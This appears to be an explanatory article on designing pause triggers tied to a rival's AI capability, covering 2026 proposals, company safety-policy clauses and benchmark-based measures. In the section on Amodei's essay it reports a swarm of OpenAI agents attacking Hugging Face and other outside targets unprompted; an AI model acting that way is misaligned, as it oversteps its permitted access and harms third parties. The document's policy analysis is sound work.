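# Defining when a rival's AI capability triggers a pause

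## What it means for a pause to depend on a rival's capability

A capability-parity trigger is a condition that starts a pause in artificial intelligence (AI) development when a rival reaches a set level of capability or comes within a set distance of the leader. A pause here means an agreed stop or limit on developing more capable AI. The leader is the developer or country with the most capable systems, and the rival is the one whose progress the condition tracks. Two parties can agree on a trigger in advance even if they disagree about how soon it will be met.

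None of the best-known proposals of 2026 contains a complete trigger of this kind. But several depend on the size of the American lead over China, and they contain most of the arguments for and against waiting to pause until a rival is close.

### The frontier, and how developers build a model

The frontier means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. In late 2026 those systems belong to three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese developers are some months behind. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, puts the American lead in raw capability at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead suggests because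 much Chinese progress comes from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and from algorithms that Americans discovered. The rival's speed therefore depends partly on the leader's, which complicates any condition that compares the two.

Unreleased systems also make a rival's capability harder to judge. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI invoked its "critical" risk threshold for a model named Astra and locked the model down. An outsider who judged OpenAI by its public products in those weeks would have underestimated its capability.

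Developers build a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network (a program with a vast number of adjustable values) repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the values to make the correct fragments more probable. Pretraining loss measures how bad the predictions still are, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing software, a grader scores the attempts, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, credits most of the new capabilities of mid-2026 to more reinforcement learning, run on older computing clusters. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore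 differ a great deal in what they can do.

### The parts of a trigger

Any capability-parity trigger fits one sentence with blanks:

If measure M of rival R reaches threshold T, as certified by V, the parties begin pause P on day D.

A complete pause rule, with invented numbers, might require American and Chinese developers to stop all large training runs thirty days after the best model from any Chinese developer scores 150 on a named index, as certified by a panel that both governments accept.

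M is hard to fill in because, as Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?*, a country can lead in mathematics and trail in robotics, or build the best model while its competitor puts weaker ones into more factories. He would ask whether a difference in capability changes what one side can do to the other, which a general leaderboard does not measure. R also needs care, since "China" could mean one company, any company under Chinese jurisdiction, or a state project that publishes nothing.

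The AI Futures Project lists independent auditors, a government agency, staff from competing companies and whistleblowers as options for V, with access ranging from public information to a place inside the company. The group made this list for limits the United States would place on its own developers, which the government can compel to grant access. In a parity trigger, V has to judge a foreign developer, which may be unwilling to cooperate.

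P can be quite simple. In the group's plainest version, companies must use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, which leaves none for training. One weakness the group notes is that companies might generate training data early and save it for later. A long interval between certification and day D would make that easier.

The threshold can take three forms. Write M_L for the leader's score and M_R for the rival's.

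- Fixed-level trigger: M_R ≥ T. The rival's score reaches a number set in advance.
- Gap trigger: M_L − M_R ≤ d. The rival's score is within d points of the leader's.
- Lag trigger: t − s ≤ k, where t is today and s is the date on which the leader first had the rival's present score. The rival is no more than k months behind.

A fixed-level trigger and a gap trigger can give quite different results in the same race. Suppose the leader scores 100 and the rival 88, and both gain 2 points a month. As long as that pace holds, the rival stays 12 points and six months behind. A trigger set to fire when the rival reaches 100 fires after six months, when the leader is at 112, but one set to fire when the gap narrows to 10 points never does.

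If the leader and the rival both speed up to 4 points a month, the gap stays at 12 points. The lag, however, falls by one month every month until it settles at three months, because the leader now covers 12 points in half the time. A trigger set at a four-month lag fires after two months, even though the rival has not gained on the leader.

If instead the leader stops at 100 and the rival continues at 2 points a month, the gap closes in six months. The lag stays at six months until the rival catches up, because the leader reached each score six months before the rival did. A lag trigger would therefore miss a rival catching up with a leader that had already stopped, which is when people would most want to know.

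The lag form has one technical advantage. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change it, because it depends only on who reached which score first. A gap of 12 points, by contrast, can't be interpreted until someone defines what a point is worth. The fixed-level form is the only one that doesn't require measuring the leader.

### Triggers, release clauses and other conditions

A release clause also depends on measuring a rival's progress, but that progress frees a developer from a restriction instead of imposing one. A finding that a Chinese developer is within three months of the frontier could start a pause under one agreement and end it under another. The AI Futures Project applies the logic of a release clause when it recommends that the United States slow down alone at first, since the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. A developer that wants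 to keep going has reason to understate a rival's progress under a trigger and to exaggerate it under a release clause.

Many conditional pauses do not depend on a rival's capability. Most people who discuss a complete pause want a mutual one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, and the campaign group Pause AI asks for a treaty that China would also sign. Such a pause would depend on whether China takes part, regardless of what its models can do. An earlier scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, tied a pause to tests for dangerous capabilities, so developers would stop because of what a model could do rather than how close competitors were to each other.

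### The case for waiting until rivals are close

A leader far ahead of its rivals can hope to reach a decisive capability alone, and a pause takes that chance away. When a rival is a month behind, the chance is mostly gone already, so the leader gives up less by pausing.

The other main reason to tie a pause to a rival's capability is that a pause among developers at the frontier binds everyone able to go further. If the only serious rival is two years behind, its promise not to pass the leader would not restrict it for two years, and it has good reason to refuse any freeze that would keep it in second place. A freeze at parity leaves both sides level, which the rival's government should find easier to accept.

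A conditional promise also deals with the fear of stopping alone, because nobody loses ground if everyone near the frontier stops on the same day. In the summer of 2026, employees of the leading companies acknowledged that no single laboratory could slow down by itself without falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

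Another argument for delaying a pause is that safety researchers can make better use of the time once models are more capable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that researchers can learn much more from today's models. The AI Futures Project likewise values extra time most when capable AI systems can help with the safety work. But this is a reason to wait for the leader's models to improve, not the rival's, so a pause triggered by parity would start at the right time only by chance.

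### The case against

A pause that begins when the rival reaches a fixed threshold starts late, because the leader is already past that threshold. Let T be the threshold, g the leader's margin on the day the rival reaches it, and C the level at which systems become dangerous. The pause begins before the leader passes C only if T + g < C, so the drafters would have to set T well below C and guess g years ahead. A gap or lag trigger can't ensure that the pause begins before the leader passes C, because it can fire at any level of capability or never fire.

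Fast progress makes this much worse. Hammond expects that once AI systems do all the research that produces new models, an advance that used to take three to six months will arrive at least once a day. On that steep forecast, a leader four months ahead would have made about 120 such advances before its rival made the first. The AI Futures Project also worries that governments waiting for a milestone may change their minds before it arrives, or agree that it has arrived only after developers have passed more dangerous ones. The milestone it considers is the full automation of software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030.

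Waiting also increases the number of parties a pause must cover, and each further developer that reaches the frontier can reject the pause or violate it. The American government can restrict American companies on its own authority, though some measures may need Congress. An international pause needs at least one more government, takes longer to set up, and requires both sides to accept the same auditors.

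American companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, so developing AI at full speed may give China the same capabilities soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead at the capability levels that matter. A growing lead is also dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

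The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects the prisoner's dilemma framing altogether. He argues that if the work is dangerous enough, continuing is a bad choice even for a laboratory whose competitors continue, and that one laboratory stopping makes it easier for the next. Mowshowitz, who quotes the argument, was not yet persuaded, but within two weeks he had become less sure of his own position. Irving says his conclusion depends on how large the danger is. If he is right about the danger, a laboratory has little reason to wait for parity before pausing.

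On balance, the reasons for waiting are good reasons to think a rival might sign, but much weaker reasons to think the pause would begin in time.

### The positions of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing development without stopping it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reprints the text and counts 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which is probably why so many could sign. The blog Noahpinion ran an essay on the question of what "pacing" would actually mean. In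 terms of the sentence above, the signatories wanted governments to be able to carry out P but did not fill in the other blanks.

Amodei's first essay followed in September. He argued for slowing down because AI systems were contributing more and more to building their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face and other outside targets without being told to. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then common limits among developers in democracies, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. Bauschard reports that Amodei argued democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China, because a Chinese lead would put them in grave danger.

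The lead therefore limits how much caution the leader can exercise, and that amount shrinks as a rival catches up. Under a parity trigger, the rival's catching up would start the pause. Amodei also wanted a larger lead, and asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that officials at the Chinese commerce ministry took the essay as fresh evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony". A government that reads the plan this way will probably distrust any threshold the leader drafts.

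Amodei (2026) published his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, the same day OpenAI's leaders proposed limits based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text). He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposes five principles for a law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence had already endorsed steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

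The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. The waiting period starts with the developer's own new model, so each laboratory applies the limit to itself and needs no knowledge of any rival.

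The AI Futures Project replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the waiting period but estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months. He estimates a delay of about two weeks for the 14-day version and two or three days for the delayed pretraining run, which he thinks is slightly too low. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Under this plan, the start of the pause doesn't depend on a rival's capability, and China's conduct affects only whether the pause ends.

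Much of the disagreement stems from different estimates of how long the safety work will take. In his first essay, Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, the American lead might be long enough to cover the lower end of that range. Lifland expects the work to take many years, longer than any plausible lead, so he thinks a deal with China is probably unavoidable.

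Amodei has since said that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, as Betz (2026) reported on 7 December in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. This is again a condition about participation. It could be met whether Chinese developers were two months or two years behind, provided that they stopped too and others could check that they had.

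## Company commitments that already turn on a rival's progress

Frontier AI developers have already published commitments that depend on a competitor's progress. Each company wrote its own and decides when it applies. Only OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits a company to stop because another is close to a set capability. The later commitments from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly loosen a company's duties when competitors catch up or take less care.

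### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It made the promise out of concern that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. The company would settle the specifics case by case, but it suggests that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

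The trigger is a forecast that the other project has a greater than 50% chance of building AGI within 24 months, which is equivalent to a median forecast of less than two years. A forecast has one advantage over a test score: it can trigger a pause before anyone reaches the dangerous level.

But OpenAI doesn't say who would make the forecast. If OpenAI makes it, the company is deciding whether to give up its own business. The other project knows more about its own prospects, but it would gain a competitor's help by giving a high estimate.

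It is also unclear what "success" means. It presumably means building AGI, though in a clause about safety it could mean building AGI safely. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and a 70% chance that the result is safe if it does. The chance of safe AGI is then 42%, so the project meets the trigger on the first reading but not on the second. The definition of AGI, a term on which OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also came to depend, is just as ambiguous. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most tasks or most wages, and might or might not include physical labour.

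OpenAI doesn't specify what evidence would count either. A two-year window that opens in December 2026 closes in December 2028. Members of the AI Futures Project, a small group, have median forecasts on both sides of that date for fully automated software engineering, a narrower milestone. They would therefore disagree about whether a trigger of this kind had been met.

The words "before we do" are also a problem when the race is close. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that small, several companies could each have a better-than-even chance within the same two years, and the suggested trigger doesn't specify which of them OpenAI should help.

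Even if OpenAI honoured the clause in full, AI development might not slow down. OpenAI would stop competing, but the project it joined would continue with more help and perhaps finish sooner. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause as a way of helping others to advance safety instead of racing them. Someone drafting a pause could use the same condition but would need a different consequence.

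OpenAI has never announced that the condition was met. In April 2026 it published new principles that did not include the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported this as a sign that the company would no longer step aside. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in late June, with the clause unchanged.

### Anthropic's rules on competitors

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version, from September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The trigger was therefore the capability of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic made much the same promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), committing not to train or deploy models capable of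 catastrophic harm without sufficient safeguards.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned competitors only as a possible reason to lower its required safeguards. Anthropic kept the right to do so if another developer passed, or was about to pass, the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, points out that the policy had always contained a warning of this kind, although many readers thought the commitments were binding.

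Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company has since amended the policy four times. In the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations if others don't.

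An appendix sets out when competitors' behaviour changes Anthropic's duties. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment for as long as it needs to make that argument, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The duty to delay therefore ends if Anthropic believes a competitor has closed enough of the gap.

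Anthropic also commits to match or exceed its competitors' overall protection, and to delay until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety. Its commitment on single safeguards is weaker. If a competitor adopts a clearly better one that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

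A single close competitor that cannot show its models are safe is enough to remove both duties to delay. Given how close Amodei thinks the American companies are, this may well be the normal case. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it would "strongly consider" pausing in circumstances the appendix doesn't cover, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

The standards of proof also favour continuing over pausing. Anthropic needs clear evidence about its competitors before it takes on a leader's duty, but the duty ends if it merely stops believing that it leads. It doesn't define "soon" or "significant lead", so a three-month lead over OpenAI might or might not qualify. It also concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

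The chief executive and a designated officer judge whether each risk assessment is adequate. Sometimes Anthropic may justify going ahead largely on the grounds of marginal risk, meaning that its systems add relatively little to the danger other developers' systems already create. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must then approve the report, which must also compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months with redactions, so outsiders might learn that a rival's progress affected a decision without seeing the evidence.

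### Judging the threshold from inside

Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. Either of two conditions is enough. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects progress at double the usual rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration likely.

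Doubling here means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled when that gain takes only one year. The baseline must cover at least three generations of models. In July Anthropic added that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

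Anthropic applied this test to itself in August and put the acceleration below a factor of two. The evaluation group METR examined confidential data and found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by 15 July.

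On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. But the duties in the appendix depend on having, or being about to have, a highly capable *model*, and Anthropic didn't identify one in the filing.

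To know whether it leads, Anthropic would have to make the same judgement about every competitor without their internal data. It had already admitted to investors that it failed to notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. If neither a company with all its own records nor an outside evaluator with privileged access can settle whether 1.97 has become 2, a reliable finding about a secretive rival is unlikely.

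Twenty days after the filing, Amodei announced the six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, he attributes the delay to a higher standard of alignment and security, doesn't present it as a duty under the competitor appendix, and mentions competitors only to show how big a sacrifice six weeks is. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic might extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the weeks for later stages of training anyway. To rule that out, an outsider would need to see how the company used its computers.

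### Loosening safeguards after a rival's release

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause to the Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks from advanced models. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and find that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

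A release is much easier to verify than a forecast of AGI, because it happens on a known date and outsiders can test the product. But the clause doesn't cover systems that a rival uses only internally. A rival could also be well behind OpenAI and still release something dangerous enough to count.

Such a clause exists partly because safeguards cost money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework and introducing monitoring that used about 20% more computing power. A competitor without such monitoring would save that expense. But OpenAI was tightening its safeguards that summer, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the reasons as the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about OpenAI's own model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which placed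 the model at the company's highest level of cyber risk on 1 September, still linked to the framework of April 2025.

OpenAI has not announced an adjustment under the clause, which is some evidence that it hasn't made one, because the clause requires a public acknowledgement. Silence from Anthropic is less informative, since its appendix doesn't require an announcement when the company concludes that it has gained or lost a significant lead.

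Google DeepMind has a looser equivalent. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It argued that some protections do society little good unless every relevant developer applies them. This condition concerns other companies' precautions, so a rival could match DeepMind's capabilities without affecting it.

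| Clause | Direction | Measure | Judge | Public notice | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: stop and assist | A rival's approach to AGI stops OpenAI | Suggested: over 50% chance of success within two years | Not named | Not required | None |
| Anthropic: in the lead | A rival's approach ends the duty to delay | Whether a competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic | No specific duty; risk reports may discuss it | None |
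| Anthropic: careful competitors | Rivals' strong safety creates a duty to match it | Strength of all close competitors' safety arguments | Anthropic | No specific duty; risk reports may discuss it | None |
| OpenAI: rival's release | A rival's unsafe release lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards | Release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Required | None |
| Google DeepMind: 2025 framework | Weak protocols elsewhere may loosen its own | Whether other developers adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind | Not specified | None |

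Some American states now legally require companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but a company can comply with a vague clause in many ways.

### The dispute over "meaningfully advancing the frontier"

Critics have also accused Anthropic of breaking a promise that does not appear in its scaling policy. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported that the largest version beat rivals, including OpenAI's GPT-4, on most common benchmarks. Several people in AI safety objected because they had understood Anthropic to have promised not to "meaningfully advance the frontier". They relied largely on recollections of private conversations, so the two sides had no agreed wording.

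Anthropic had acted on a similar idea. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained that it trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy the model once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. In effect, competitors' progress ended Anthropic's restraint, though the company had published no figure for how narrow the gap had to be.

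Amodei argues that being ahead gives a company more influence over how others behave but also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. That claim is about the company's judgement over several years, so it can't establish whether any one release went too far.

Even a written version of the promise would have needed clearer definitions. "Meaningfully" could refer to a margin on a benchmark, a new kind of ability, or how much a release makes competitors hurry. "The frontier" could mean the best public model or the best model in existence. If OpenAI or Google already had a stronger private model, Claude 3 advanced only the public frontier. People outside those companies couldn't tell in March 2024 whether either had one.

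## Benchmark scores and capability indices as the measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Benchmark scores, like those Anthropic reported for Claude 3, are the obvious first measure to consider for a pause trigger, because anyone with access to a rival's model can run the same test and should get roughly the same score.

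### A trigger based on one benchmark

In July 2025, a drafter might well have chosen FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI had just launched. The best model then scored about 5%. A fixed-level trigger could have started the pause when any Chinese model reached 50%, a score that would have looked a long way off.

Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. OpenAI's results table, reprinted by the software company Vellum, lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.8% and its Opus 5 at 73.2%. Epoch had revised the problems in the meantime, so the scores from the two dates aren't perfectly comparable, but a test that had been nearly impossible for AI models was now clearly close to solved. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports scores of 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking benchmark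 ExploitBench.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. If governments took two years to negotiate a treaty, the benchmark it named could be saturated by the time they signed.

A gap trigger fails when the benchmark saturates. Once the leader is at 98%, its score can hardly rise, so a rival that climbs to 96% looks nearly level even if the leader has moved far ahead. A lag trigger can instead overstate the leader's advantage. When the rival also reaches the ceiling, its score stops changing, so the calculated lag grows by a month every month even if the rival is catching up. A fixed-level trigger set at 50% still marks the same level of performance, but a rival that reaches it in 2027 might be far behind the frontier.

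The ceiling can also be well below 100%. MMLU, published in 2020, is a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to genetics, on which random guessing gets 25%. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that knew every subject perfectly would get about 93%. A model that scored well above that would probably have learned the mistakes in the answer key.

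Frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024, and Lee points out that differences this small could be random noise. Any two of those models would meet a trigger set at a gap of five points or less. A newer exam, Humanity's Last Exam, is also moving toward saturation, with the best score rising from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. A percentage on one exam has no obvious equivalent on the other, so parties that replaced a saturated test would have to negotiate the threshold again.

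### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A capability index is meant to stay useful for longer than the individual tests it combines. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which was funded by Google DeepMind, presents a method for putting many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses a version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks according to its *Overview*. The method was designed to study long-run trends in AI, and it is harder to show that a particular rival has come close enough to trigger a pause.

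The method borrows from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model gets one number for its ability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, approaching zero as ability falls below difficulty and 100% as it rises above. The slope sets how steep the curve is in the middle. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4.

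| Model's index score | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. Because ARC-AGI scores rise more steeply, the benchmark is very good at separating models near its own difficulty, but it saturates sooner.

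Two models that have never taken the same benchmark can be compared through a third model that has taken one benchmark in common with each. Suppose benchmarks X and Z both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on X, so its ability equals X's difficulty. Model B has taken only Z and scores 50% there, so its ability equals Z's difficulty. A third model scores 73% on X and 27% on Z. By the formula, its ability is 10 points above X's difficulty and 10 points below Z's. Z is therefore 20 points harder than X, and B is 20 points more able than A. Epoch estimates the abilities of all its models and the difficulties and slopes of all its benchmarks together.

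The scale has no maximum, and its zero point and unit size are arbitrary because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Epoch fixes the zero point and unit size by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A threshold of 150 would therefore mean the level of GPT-5, released in August 2025.

The other scores each have an uncertainty interval, and some intervals are wide. In data that Epoch AI published for December 2025, the highest score was 154.0, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The highest Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with an interval from 139.5 to 152.5. That 13-point interval equaled about ten months of progress at the frontier. Another Alibaba model had almost the same score and an interval less than half as wide, so the uncertainty depends a good deal on the model.

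In November 2026 Epoch changed the statistical method behind the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified intervals. Epoch can now also calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1, which had been only three points behind in October. Drafters could use such probabilities directly, for example by starting the pause once there is a 20% chance that the rival's best model is more capable than the leader's.

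### How fast the best score is rising

The number of months that a gap in points represents depends on how fast the best score is rising. Epoch tracked the best score from December 2021 to December 2025, a record set by 17 of the 149 models. It found that two joined lines fitted these scores better than a single straight line, with the join on 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which Epoch describes as a speed-up of about 90%.

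With so few records, the size of the change is uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier pace, and the change could have come anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. Epoch didn't test a smooth exponential curve, so the acceleration may have been gradual. On the central estimates, a ten-point gap represented more than 14 months of progress before the change and less than eight months after it. A trigger drafted in early 2024 as a fixed point gap would therefore have represented a rather different number of months a year later.

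Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous best. Bogaart and colleagues say the score is higher than the trend for reasoning models predicted, but is a single data point. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. That is quick for a statistical method, but an American lead of four to eight months could shrink a lot in that time.

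The trend in the best score also poorly predicts any single developer's progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025. OpenAI held most of the records after the 2024 speed-up, so its trend looked the same as the frontier's. If this is right, a Chinese developer could double its pace while the frontier's stayed constant, and a forecast of the gap between them that relied on the developer's earlier pace would be badly wrong.

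### Why a rival's score may mislead

Benchmark questions often end up on the public web, sometimes with their answers, and developers train models on much of the web. A model can then score well by recalling answers it couldn't have worked out. Researchers call this contamination, and one way to check for it is to test the model on newer material. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an Epoch experiment in which GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the hardest setting of Slay the Spire, a nearly decade-old video game, and 35% at the hardest setting of the 2026 sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a model that had only memorised advice about the old game should have struggled with the new one.

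Tuning a model to benchmarks is harder to detect. A developer can train heavily on the kinds of problems in popular benchmarks without using the actual questions, which raises the model's score more than its general ability. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models trail closed ones. Most of the top Chinese models in the December 2025 data had open weights, so if Epoch is right, a gap trigger aimed at China would tend to start the pause too early.

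Epoch's researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own office work, such as designing graphics and drafting short reports. The open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, while the best closed models handled those fairly well. We would expect this gap if tuning had inflated the open-weight scores, but 11 tasks are too few to settle the matter. The closed models also fell short of Epoch's standards. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee. Even if we knew that a rival had matched the leader's score, we would not know whether either could automate a research organisation.

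A single score also hides how uneven models are across fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee, gave Astra 166 overall and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. If the danger is AI that builds its own successors, software skill may matter more than the overall score.

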